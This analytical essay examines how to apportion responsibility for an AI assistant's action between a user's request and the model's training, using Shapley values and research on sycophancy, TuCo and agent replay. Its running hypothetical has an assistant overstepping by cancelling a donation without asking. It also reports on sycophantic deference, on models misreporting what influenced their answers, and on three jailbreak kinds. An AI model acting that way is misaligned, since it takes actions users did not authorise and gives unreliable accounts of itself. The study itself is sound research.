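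The main attraction of the Gumbel-max trick is counterfactual stability: a replay switches to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If a changed prompt raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the replay will pick A again. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. For a single choice between cancelling and asking, the replay therefore works like the sampler that reuses one number. It would put the both-needed type at 87.5%, the top of the range, and the disposition would never decide alone.

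Monotonicity can fail once there is a third option. Suppose the assistant can also pause the donation and, again with invented numbers, that changing the request from a report to a hard cut raises the probability of cancelling from 0.06 to 0.80 and that of pausing from 0.01 to 0.19. The probability of pausing grows by the larger factor, so in about one run in 4,000 the replay changes a cancellation under the report into a pause under the hard cut, which means the harsher request would have prevented the cancellation. Many assistants also use samplers that exclude unlikely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues note that stability is not guaranteed with such samplers.

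Long outputs are probably a bigger problem. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, then replayed it with the name changed to Maeve. The first few sentences stayed the same, but Lyra's story ended with her losing everyone she loved, while Maeve's ended with her reunited with her lost love. An assistant that writes out its reasoning before it acts could diverge in the same way. A small early change could lead it to cancel a donation it would otherwise have kept, or to keep one it would have cancelled, and there is no reason to expect all such changes to go in the direction that monotonicity requires.

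The choice of sampler also affects real text. Chatzi and colleagues took 2,000 outputs, made two separate one-token edits to each, and regenerated the text after each edit. Reusing the random draws kept the new text closer to the original than fresh draws did, but the effect was weaker with a standard sampler that goes through the vocabulary in a fixed order than with Gumbel-max. If a company's assistant runs on one of these samplers and keeps its random numbers, there is a fact about what that software would have done with another prompt, but it may depend on something as irrelevant as the order of the vocabulary.

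Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max choice mainly on the grounds that researchers have long used a similar model of human decisions. That precedent is a reasonable basis for a convention, but it gives little reason to think the convention yields the true causal type. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) treats Gumbel-max as one of many ways to link the draws for two sets of probabilities. Assuming monotonicity instead may not settle the answer either, since according to *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021), it is unknown whether monotonicity yields a unique answer when there are more than two possible outcomes.

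In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that replaying tokens is the wrong approach for agents, because the same token can mean different things in different situations. In their example, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the replay, it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to face the animal. Holding the random draws fixed makes option 2 more likely, so a cautious agent appears reckless. An assistant that chooses from a numbered menu could have the same problem if "cancel the donation" has a different number when the user asks for a report.

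Their alternative carries over the meaning of the action, such as whether it was cautious, instead of the token. They tested it on 250 short biographies by changing the model so that it wrote about women instead of men. With fixed token noise, the most likely profession changed in 40% of cases, compared with 4% under their method. But they had set the method to preserve the profession, so the result shows only that it can. To use it on the cancelled donation, we would have to decide which feature of the action to carry over, and choosing "acts without asking" could give a different answer from choosing "saves money".

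## What have measurements on language models found?

The assistant's shares so far rest on invented probabilities, and no published study seems to have measured the real ones. The closest studies are about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's opinion without good reason. They mostly find that users' opinions sway models even before developers train them to be assistants. The assistant training then strengthens the effect in some models and weakens it in others.

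### The experiment the question calls for

An experimenter would need several copies of one model that differ in a single disposition, such as how readily they act without asking, and several versions of the request, from a spending report to a hard cut. The experimenter would then give every version to every copy many times. Statisticians call this a crossed design. With two copies and two versions, it would fill in the four rows of the table in the first section.

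A factor's main effect is its average effect across both versions of the other factor. In the invented example, the main effects equal the Shapley values, 0.41 and 0.37, and the interaction is 0.66. The margin of error on the interaction would be about 0.035 with 1,000 runs of each combination and about 0.11 with 100.

It is hard to make copies of a model that differ in only one way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests a method based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one answer in each pair over the other. The researchers trained 15 models this way, using different pairs of teacher models to supply the two answers. Each trained model's sycophancy closely followed the difference in sycophancy between its two teachers. An experimenter could use this to vary one trait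 in steps, but would still have to check that the model's other behaviour had stayed the same.

Some studies vary the user but not the model. *HAS-Bench* (2026) gave the simulated user different personas on the same tasks. The success rate of an agent running on GPT-4.1 varied by up to 63 percentage points between personas on bargaining tasks. On telecom tasks, the success rate varied little, but the number of questions the agent asked the user varied by about two. So even a habit like asking questions before acting can depend on who the user is, which makes it harder to treat the model's disposition as independent of the user's input.

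*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests models under two opposed system prompts, one to support the user's autonomy and one to follow requests directly. The prompts changed the scores but not the gap between the leading models and the rest, which suggests that at least this part of the interaction between prompt and model was small. However, the autonomy prompt includes instructions for three of the behaviours that the benchmark measures, so a higher score under it partly reflects instruction-following. The models also come from different developers and differ in far more than one disposition.

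### Users' opinions at different stages of training

Some developers of open models release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A typical series starts with a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and afterwards use DPO or a similar method to train it on which answers people prefer. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same inputs, so these series come fairly close to a crossed design.

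Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model series on multiple-choice questions, with and without a preceding claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the probability that the model assigned to each letter, which let them separate how much the claim shifted those probabilities from how strongly the model favored its answer.

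The *gap* is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the option the user names, measured as a difference in log-probability. The *push* is how much the claim reduces that gap:

gap = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(named option)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model can switch to the user's option only if the user's claim shifts its preference by at least as much as the original gap between the options. A trained model that starts with a larger gap may therefore switch less often than its base model, even when the claim shifts both models equally.

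Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 1 before fine-tuning and 3 afterwards, and that the claim produces a push of 2 both times. The base model switches and the fine-tuned model doesn't. Counting switches gives a large interaction, because the claim's effect then depends entirely on the training, while measuring the push gives none. An experimenter therefore has to decide what counts as the action before dividing it. For the donation, counting cancellations makes sense because the user cares whether the money went, but we may learn little from the count about how much weight the request had in the model's choice.

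Yao and colleagues found that a claim in the prompt already influences every base model they tested. Different sources also influence base models in the same order as their fine-tuned versions, with a professor's claim having more effect than an unreliable person's. Later training changes the size of these effects and makes the models harder to sway.

When the user replies to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly keep their answer. Every checkpoint from after the later training drops correct answers more often than its base, even when both held the answer equally firmly. If the objection names another option, most of the trained models give up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This closely resembles the donation example, since it usually takes both the user's objection and the later training. Deferring to a claim in the prompt,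 by contrast, doesn't need the later training, although it still depends on what the model learned from predicting text.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a much larger set of 741 checkpoints from 30 series. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, such as that an action was morally wrong. The simulated user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The neutral remark matters because models sometimes reverse themselves without any pressure. Near the end of its early training, one model reversed itself without pressure with an average probability of 0.46.

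We can calculate an interaction term from their results. In the base version of Apertus v1 8B, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal by 0.10 more than a neutral remark did. In the released version, the difference was 0.30. The interaction between the opinion and the later training is therefore 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The opinion's Shapley value is the average of 0.10 and 0.30, which also happens to be 0.20. To calculate the training's Shapley value, we would also need the reversal rates after a neutral remark in both versions.

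Across 29 series, the opinion's effect changed by a median of 0.11 between the base and released versions, rising in some series and falling in others. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect was already 0.54 in the base model. Later training lowered it in a version trained to follow instructions and raised it in one trained to reason at length, by about 0.15 or less. Earlier in the base model's training, the effect had jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developer added data containing instructions. If we count that stage as training, training's contribution is much larger than a comparison with the base model suggests.

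Individual questions also differ widely from these averages. For one moral account, in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, an opposing opinion raised the probability that the model Hermes-3 would reverse its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. Huang and Cai found that models with the same base often give in to pressure on different questions. They scored how well one checkpoint predicts which questions a released model gives in on, beyond what its behaviour without pressure predicts. A score of 0 means the checkpoint adds nothing, and 1 means the prediction is perfect. For opposing opinions on the moral accounts, the released model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The best model trained separately from the same base scored at most 0.44, and the base itself at most 0.15. A developer therefore can't apply a model's average interaction to one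 disputed answer.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training adds the most sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models and found that SFT generally increased sycophancy the most. But in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, OLMo-3-7B's rate of agreeing with users more than doubled at the DPO stage.

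The two papers use different tests, so both could be right. Even within one test, whether SFT makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on which checkpoints we compare. The rate at which SmolLM3 gave up correct answers rose from 24.5% to 53.4% at SFT, but this was still below its base model's rate.

All of these studies change many things about the model at once. A fine-tuned checkpoint differs from its base in its knowledge of conversation, its confidence, its politeness and any tendency to agree. The results therefore show how much the effect of a user's words depends on a whole stage of training, but they don't isolate the effect of a single disposition.

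### Separating fine-tuning from pre-training inside a model

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to an individual response by looking inside the model as it processes the prompt. The method requires both the fine-tuned model and the pre-trained model it came from.

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers. It represents the text as lists of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds something to that state. TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, splits what each layer adds:

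1. Convert the prompt into the initial hidden state.
2. Run the pre-trained model's version of the layer on the current hidden state. Its output is the pre-training component.
3. Run the fine-tuned version of the layer on the same hidden state and subtract the pre-training component. The difference is the fine-tuning component.
4. Add both components to the hidden state and move on to the next layer.
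5. After the last layer, add up all the pre-training components at the final position of the prompt to get a total *P*, and all the fine-tuning components there to get a total *F*.

The two components at each layer add up exactly to what the fine-tuned layer produces, so the procedure follows the fine-tuned model's real computation. The final score compares the lengths of the two totals, treated as vectors:

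TuCo = ‖*F*‖ / (‖*P*‖ + ‖*F*‖)

If *P* has length 3 and *F* has length 1, TuCo is 0.25 whether *F* points in the same direction as *P* or in the opposite one. We therefore can't tell from the score whether fine-tuning reinforced the earlier training or worked against it.

The method also attributes some of fine-tuning's indirect effects to pre-training. In step 2, the pre-trained layer receives a hidden state that fine-tuning has altered in earlier layers. If that altered state makes the layer behave differently, the difference counts as part of *P*. The pre-training component therefore differs from what the pre-trained model would have computed on its own.

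Still, the fine-tuning component affects behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues scaled it up by 25% in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. They also found that TuCo was much lower for ordinary web text than for chat messages, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to hold conversations.

Their main results concern jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tried three kinds on seven open models. One translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, another adds an optimized string of text, and the third puts many examples of harmful answers before the request. All three lowered TuCo, and successful attacks had lower TuCo than failed ones. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, TuCo predicted success with an AUC of 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attack has lower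 TuCo than a randomly chosen failed one 87% of the time.

TuCo divides the response between pre-training and fine-tuning. It gives no share to the user, whose prompt is the input to both components. If the score for the cancelled donation were 0.3, the other 0.7 would go to pre-training. The choice of the pre-trained model as the comparison is also debatable. The jailbreak results show, though, that the user's wording of a prompt can change how much fine-tuning contributes.

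*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) also compares stages of training. It estimates, without retraining the model, how the model's behaviour would have differed if the updates from one stage had never happened. This method is closer to the but-for test than TuCo is, but again it has no separate factor for the user.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) do the reverse, holding the model fixed and changing the prompt. They look for a transformation that turns the hidden states under one prompt into those under another, then insert the transformed states into the running model. Shifting all the states by the same amount makes the behaviour more like that under the new prompt. But they needed a transformation that also mixes the numbers in the hidden state to nearly recover how the model organizes its inputs under the new prompt. This helps explain how an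 instruction works inside one model, but we would need to compare differently trained models to learn how much the effect depends on training.

### How much outputs vary with the prompt and the model

Other studies collect outputs from many prompts and models and measure their variance, a standard measure of spread. They then calculate how much of the variance is associated with the prompts and how much with the models.

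Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from surveys of human values. They repeated each question ten times in the same wording to measure random variation and also asked it in 30 different framings. They then compared the variation within each model with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across framings) / spread across models

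The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question (42%). In those cases, the noise was larger than the differences between models that researchers usually interpret as cultural. Since the ratio uses standard deviations and has no interaction term, it can't be turned into shares for the prompt and the model. But the results show signs of an interaction. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, comparable to the distance between real countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

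*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) calculates shares of variance for seven models tested on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance on tests of understanding but only 12.7% on tests of reasoning, where the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 46.3%. A model that did well on one reasoning benchmark often did poorly on another. The study has no factor for the user or the wording of the prompt, so it can't help to divide an action between a user and a model. It shows that the share attributed to differences between models can change greatly when researchers choose different tasks.

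Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) give the most complete division in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for uses for a plastic bottle. They collected 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt, which let them separate the interaction between the two from random variation. They scored how original the ideas were and counted how many each response contained.

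In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from different providers instead scored the same texts on traits such as integrity. The remaining 32.2% combines the interaction with random variation.

| What varied | Input | Model | Interaction | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas | 36.4% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Number of ideas | 4.2% | 51.3% | 10.8% | 33.7% |
| Scores given to texts | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% together with random variation | (included in interaction) |

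The prompt accounts for over a third of the variance in originality but very little of the variance in the number of ideas, even though both measures come from the same responses. Haase and colleagues think this is because some prompts asked for better ideas but none specifically asked for more. The input's share therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter varied something relevant. If someone tested the household assistant with ten polite rewordings of the same request, the input would probably get a small share, even if a different request would have changed the assistant's behavior a lot. The model's share doesn't isolate the effect of training, because it also reflects each model's architecture and default settings.

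*Brittlebench* (2026) points out that if researchers run each prompt only once, any random variation counts as an effect of the prompt, so the prompt's measured share is only an upper limit on its true share.

The size of that random variation differs a lot between studies. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), pure differences between repeats accounted for about 1% of the variance, compared with 34% for the number of ideas. *ReasonBENCH* assigns variance to factors in a fixed order, with the number of tokens used last, so any variation that token use shares with earlier factors is credited to those factors. The same happens in the Shapley orders where the first of two overlapping factors gets the credit.

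The shares depend on whether we look at single outputs or averages, even with the same data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses safety ratings that language models gave to other models' answers. Differences between repeats were a large source of variation for individual answers, but most of them cancelled out in the overall average, where they contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. The choice of rating model contributed 43.8% of that variance. A developer tracking an assistant's average behaviour can therefore mostly ignore chance, but a user trying to explain a single action, such as one that lost them a donation, can't.

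### Why these shares don't divide a single action

A share of variance measures how much of the difference between cases is associated with a factor. It depends on how often the factor differs between cases, which is irrelevant to what caused a particular cancellation. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar objection to dividing traits between genes and environment.

We can see this in the regular version of the donation example, where the assistant cancels only if both factors are present. Let *p* be the proportion of households that ask for a hard cut and *q* the proportion whose assistant acts without asking, with the two independent of each other. The total variance is *pq*(1 − *pq*), and it splits into three parts:

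- instruction: *q*² × *p*(1 − *p*)
- disposition: *p*² × *q*(1 − *q*)
- interaction: *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)

The table gives each part as a share of the total for four invented populations.

| Households that ask for a hard cut | Assistants that act without asking | Instruction | Disposition | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
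| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In every population, both factors were necessary for each cancellation. But if nearly everyone asks for a hard cut, the disposition explains most of the variance, because it distinguishes the households that lost a donation from those that didn't. If every household has the same assistant, the developer could truthfully report that the model explained none of the variance, even if it cancelled thousands of donations.

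Variance shares can also make the interaction look small. Suppose we run the noisy version with equal numbers of households in each of its four rows. The instruction accounts for 22.7% of the variance, the disposition for 18.5%, the interaction for 14.7% and random variation for 44.1%. Yet the interaction makes up about 85% of the rise in probability. The difference arises partly because each main effect contains half of the interaction. An interaction share of 12% for original ideas therefore doesn't show that prompts and models mostly work separately.

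These studies can still help someone choose what to change across a group of users. If most of the variance in that group is associated with the choice of model, switching models is likely to matter more than rewriting prompts. But to divide responsibility for one cancelled donation, we need to know what the assistant would have done with a different request or a different disposition.

### Running an agent again from a chosen step

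An agent often takes many steps before it does something harmful, and a developer may want to know which one to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that returns to a chosen step, lets the same model decide again and then continues the run from there. Repeating this many times shows how often the bad outcome still happens. Shah reports that language models asked to read the record and name the step at fault reach an accuracy of about 14% at best on one benchmark.

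Re-running an early step also re-runs every random decision after it. Suppose the assistant opens the account, decides what to cut and then writes a summary. Whatever happens in the first step, it decides to cancel the donation 80% of the time. In the actual run, it cancelled. If we run it again from the first step, it keeps the donation in 20% of the new runs. This happens only because the assistant makes the later decision again, but it makes opening the account appear to have mattered.

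Shah's solution is to look for the latest step at which re-running the agent still makes a clear difference. Re-running from the decision saves the donation 20% of the time, but re-running from the summary never does, so the tool identifies the decision as the point where the agent committed itself.

This rule picks out only one step, so it doesn't work well when two steps were both necessary. If we rerun each step while keeping the other at its actual value, each can appear responsible for the whole outcome, and the effects add up to about 2. This is the same double counting as in the donation example, and Shah also uses Shapley values to remove it. In a simulated case with two necessary steps and one irrelevant step, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The correct total was 0.91, because the outcome would still happen 9% of the time if the agent made all its decisions again.

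These numbers divide an outcome among an agent's steps. The user's message and the model stay the same in each new run, so the method measures how much depended on the choices the agent happened to make. The tool can also edit the conversation at a chosen step or switch to another model from that step onwards. An experimenter could combine these to run the crossed design on a real agent. So far, Shah has checked the attributions only against synthetic cases with known answers. To separate a step's direct effect from the effects of later random choices, an experimenter would need to reuse the same random numbers, which Shah considers difficult once the two runs have diverged.

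### Can a model tell when the user changed its answer?

It would be much easier to ask the assistant whether it acted because of the user's request. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can answer a simpler version of this question. They gave a model a factual question and the user's suggested answer, then asked it to end its response by naming any information it had relied on.

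They checked the model's statement by removing the suggestion and asking the question four more times. When the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model gave it at least three times. They excluded cases in which it did so exactly twice. This is a but-for test of the user's input, with repeated runs to allow for chance.

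Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models and found that they did poorly, with balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a model credits suggestions that influenced the result, and how often it correctly gives no credit to suggestions that made no difference. Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.66, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of those that made no difference.

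Zhou and colleagues took responses from four smaller open models and rewrote only the final statement to match the result of the removal test. Training on these examples raised the models' balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

Training a model to report the influence in its reasoning didn't work nearly as well. One model trained this way reached 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part the user reads. Even with the successful method, one trained model still made mistakes in about one in six cases across several kinds of information, and training only on users' suggestions made models worse at reporting the influence of other sources.

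Passing this test shows that a model can report that it would have answered differently without the user's suggestion, but not that it can predict how a model with different training would have answered. In the donation example, the model might accurately state, "I would not have cancelled this without your request to cut spending", even though its trained disposition was equally necessary. A user could easily read this as putting all the responsibility on the request.

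Checking whether the model agrees with the user is also an unreliable way to detect influence. Zhou and colleagues tested a rule that attributes the model's answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match. It scored between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, mainly because models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. When the suggestion was correct, the rule performed close to chance for the Qwen models, since they could often answer correctly without it.

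A similar problem affects counts of how often deployed models express the same values as their users. If a user talks about thrift and the assistant recommends a thrifty option, the assistant may have adopted the user's value, or it may recommend thrift to everyone. To tell these apart, researchers would have to remove the user's remarks about thrift and rerun the conversation.

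## Does the split depend on an arbitrary baseline?

The split depends heavily on the baseline, which is the alternative request and model we compare the actual ones with. We calculated all the shares in the noisy example by comparing the instruction with a request for a spending report, and the family's model with one that checks first. Other baselines are about as easy to defend, and they can change the instruction's share of the rise in probability from 53% to 85% or 10%.

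### Three comparisons for one cancellation

In all three comparisons, the user asks for a hard cut, the model acts without asking, and it cancels the donation with probability 0.80. Only the alternatives differ, and their probabilities are again invented.

The first comparison is the familiar one. The instruction adds 0.08 with the model that checks first and 0.74 with the model the family had:

(0.08 + 0.74)/2 = 0.41, out of a rise of 0.78, or 53%

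(The earlier figure of 51% was a share of the whole 0.80, including the background.)

For the second comparison, we keep the spending report but compare the family's model with another developer's. This rival model cancels in 60% of runs when the user asks for a hard cut and in 2% when the user asks for a report. The instruction therefore adds 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 with the rival model and still adds 0.74 with the family's:

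(0.58 + 0.74)/2 = 0.66, out of a rise of 0.78, or 85%

For the third, we go back to the model that checks first but compare the instruction with what a typical user asks for, which is moderate savings. That request leads to a cancellation with probability 0.05 with the check-first model and 0.70 with the family's. The hard cut adds only 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 with the first and 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 with the second:

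(0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075, out of a rise of 0.75, or 10%

| Compared with | Neither | Instruction only | Disposition only | Both | Instruction's value | Disposition's value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, check-first model | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Report, rival model | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Moderate savings, check-first model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.05 |

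If the user and the developer had agreed to split the cost of replacing a $100 donation according to these shares, the user would pay $53, $85 or $10. This range is wider than the one Luo and colleagues' four apportionment rules produced from a single set of frequencies.

The user is the same in the second comparison, and replacing the hard cut with a report still lowers the probability of a cancellation by 0.74. The user's share rises because the rival model would probably have cancelled too, so replacing the family's model lowers the probability by 0.20 instead of 0.70. A developer's share can therefore fall because competitors' models become more careless, even if its own model stays the same. Likewise, a user's share falls if other users start to make harsher requests.

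Reporting the interaction separately doesn't solve this, because the interaction also varies. It is 0.66 in the first comparison, 0.16 in the second and 0.05 in the third. A reader could infer from the first figure that the danger comes from combining the two factors, and from the last that they work almost independently.

We can also change both baselines at once. Suppose the rival model cancels with probability 0.45 when a typical user asks for moderate savings. A comparison case closer to the actual one leaves a smaller rise to divide, here only 0.35. The instruction then gets 0.125 and the disposition gets 0.225. The remaining 0.45 is background.

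### Which question does each baseline answer?

The table lists some candidates for each side.

| Side | Compared with | Question |
|---|---|---|
| User | An empty prompt | Did the assistant need any message in order to act? |
| User | A spending report | Did it matter that the user asked for a cut and not for information? |
| User | A typical user's request | Did it matter that this user asked for more than most? |
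| User | The opposite wish | Would a user who wanted to keep the donation have kept it? |
| Model | An untrained network | Did the action need any training at all? |
| Model | The pre-trained model | What did the later training as an assistant add? |
| Model | A rival model | Did it matter which product the family chose? |
| Model | An equally capable model with other values | Did this disposition matter? |

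Choosing an untrained network as the baseline makes training a but-for cause of everything the assistant does. Such a network may look like the most neutral choice because it has had no training, but its parameters are random, so it answers every prompt with gibberish and never cancels anything. Training was therefore as necessary for asking permission as for acting without it.

The shares are no more informative. With an untrained network as the baseline, the first two probabilities are 0, and the instruction gets 0.37 of the 0.80 and training gets 0.43. In general,

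training's part = ½ × (1 + *v*(*D*)/*v*(*I*, *D*))

Both probabilities in this formula come from the trained model, so the result measures only how much the action depended on the request. Suppose a more careful assistant asks permission to cancel the donation in 80% of runs with a hard cut and 6% of runs with a report. Training gets 54% of the credit for asking, the same share it got for cancelling without asking. A developer therefore can't use this split to find out whether training made the assistant overstep.

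Using an empty prompt as the baseline causes the same problem on the user's side. If the assistant does nothing until someone writes to it, the user is a but-for cause of everything it does.

The pre-trained model is a more useful baseline, and TuCo uses it to measure fine-tuning's contribution. But a model that has only learned to predict text might continue the user's message instead of acting on it. If it never cancels the donation, that may be because it can't operate a bank account rather than because it is more cautious.

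The last baseline in the table avoids this by keeping the model's abilities the same. It comes closest to what people mean when they ask about a disposition, but somebody has to build the other model, and "other values" could mean many things. One model might check before every change, another might check only before changes that affect other people, and a third might never touch donations.

The opposite wish matters most as a baseline for the user's preferences, rather than their words. In the earlier invented example, nine in ten users who want to keep the donation still send the bare instruction, so they lose it with probability 0.722 with the family's model. With the check-first model, the probability is 0.092, if putting the charity off limits lowers it to 0.02 there too. Being willing to lose the donation therefore adds 0.078 with the family's model and 0.008 with the check-first model.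 The average is 0.043, so the user's attitude to the donation gets 6% of the total rise of 0.708, compared with the 53% that the user's words get when the baseline is a request for a report.

### One training process or three stages?

The split depends on how we count the factors as well as on the baseline. Suppose the developer trained the model in three stages, all necessary for the disposition. If we count each stage as a separate factor, the regular version of the example has four necessary factors, and the Shapley value gives each 1/4. The user's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although the message, the model and the cancellation are the same.

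The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, is designed for factors that belong in groups. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the Shapley value applied first between groups and then within them. If the user is one group and the three training stages are another, each group gets 1/2, and the stages split their half equally, getting 1/6 each.

*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives a formula based on Harsanyi's dividends, the amounts that combinations of factors produce only together. Each dividend is split equally among the groups that have a member in the combination, and each group's share is then split equally among its members in that combination. Here, the four factors produce the whole dividend of 1 together, so the user gets 1/(2 × 1) = 1/2 and each training stage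 gets 1/(2 × 3) = 1/6. The paper also cites a general result that a group's total under the Owen value equals the Shapley value it would get as a single player. The user therefore keeps 1/2 however many stages the developer divides the training into.

This works only if we already know the groups. If one company pre-trained the model and another carried out the later stages, there might be three groups, and the user would get 1/3. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the game, so people shouldn't compare scores across groupings. The same problem arises when researchers group an image's pixels before calculating each group's importance. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, find that the method's effectiveness depends critically on these groups, and they propose a better way to form them. A household that deals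 with only one company has a fairly good reason to treat training as one group, but that reason comes from the contract, not from the causes of the cancellation.

Listing the same thing twice can raise the user's share instead. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) take a model with two input features, A and B, and add a third that always equals B. They use a version of the Shapley value that estimates missing features from the known ones, so B and its copy can each be inferred from the other. Adding the copy changes A's score as well as B's.

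We can reproduce this by listing the model's version number next to its disposition, assuming that each reveals the other. The instruction now comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds 0.08. In the other two-thirds, it comes after the disposition, the version number or both, and adds 0.74. Its value is (0.08 + 2 × 0.74)/3 = 0.52, up from 0.41. The disposition and the version number get 0.13 each, so adding a redundant entry lowers the training's total from 0.37 to 0.26.

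Janzing and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it credits each variable only with the variation it adds itself. An exact copy adds none, so it gets no share and leaves the other shares unchanged. But the measure's Shapley-based shares can still change if we leave out an intermediate step that does add variation. Training stages are such steps, so we can't use the measure to decide how many of them to list.

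### How should we describe the action?

The value function *v* gives the probability of an action under a particular description. The examples so far have described the action as "cancelled this donation without asking", but broader descriptions also fit the same event. The table adds two of these, with invented probabilities and the original baselines.

| Description | Neither | Instruction only | Disposition only | Both | Instruction's part of the rise |
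|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled this donation without asking | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 53% |
| Changed something in the account without asking | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 33% |
| Reduced the household's spending, with or without asking | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 94% |

These differences make sense because the user asked for lower spending, and even a model that checks first would usually have achieved it. The tendency not to ask came mostly from training. A developer who says the assistant "reduced spending" and a user who says it "changed the account without permission" are both describing the same event truthfully, but they will calculate very different shares.

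Suppose we instead describe the action as the exact sequence of steps the assistant took, including every word of its summary. Almost any other request or model would have produced a different sequence, so the probability of this one is close to 0 unless both factors are present. Kumar and colleagues point out that the Shapley value always divides such cases equally. The choice of baseline then hardly matters, but only because nearly every action described in this much detail is split about 50–50.

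We also have to choose a scale for the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare explanations of a single model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability to its complement) and its final yes-or-no decision. The explanations can differ on which feature matters most, and even on whether a feature raised or lowered the result.

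For the three comparisons of the cancelled donation, the instruction accounts for 53%, 85% and 10% of the rise on the probability scale and 55%, 80% and 15% on the log-odds scale. If we count only whether a cancellation was more likely than not, the shares are 50%, 100% and 0%. The scale matters less than the baseline here, except that the yes-or-no version exaggerates the differences between the comparisons.

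### The dispute over baselines in machine learning

People who use Shapley values to explain machine learning models have argued about baselines for years. To find out what a feature contributed to a prediction, they need to know what the model would predict without it. Most models can't run with an input missing, so some other value, the baseline, has to take its place.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this undermines the usual defence of these explanations. The axioms determine a unique way to divide a given value function, but not the value function itself. Several methods therefore give different results, though each is defended as the only fair one. Sundararajan and Najmi also show that one common method, which fills in missing features by predicting them from the known ones, can give credit to a feature that the model never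 uses.

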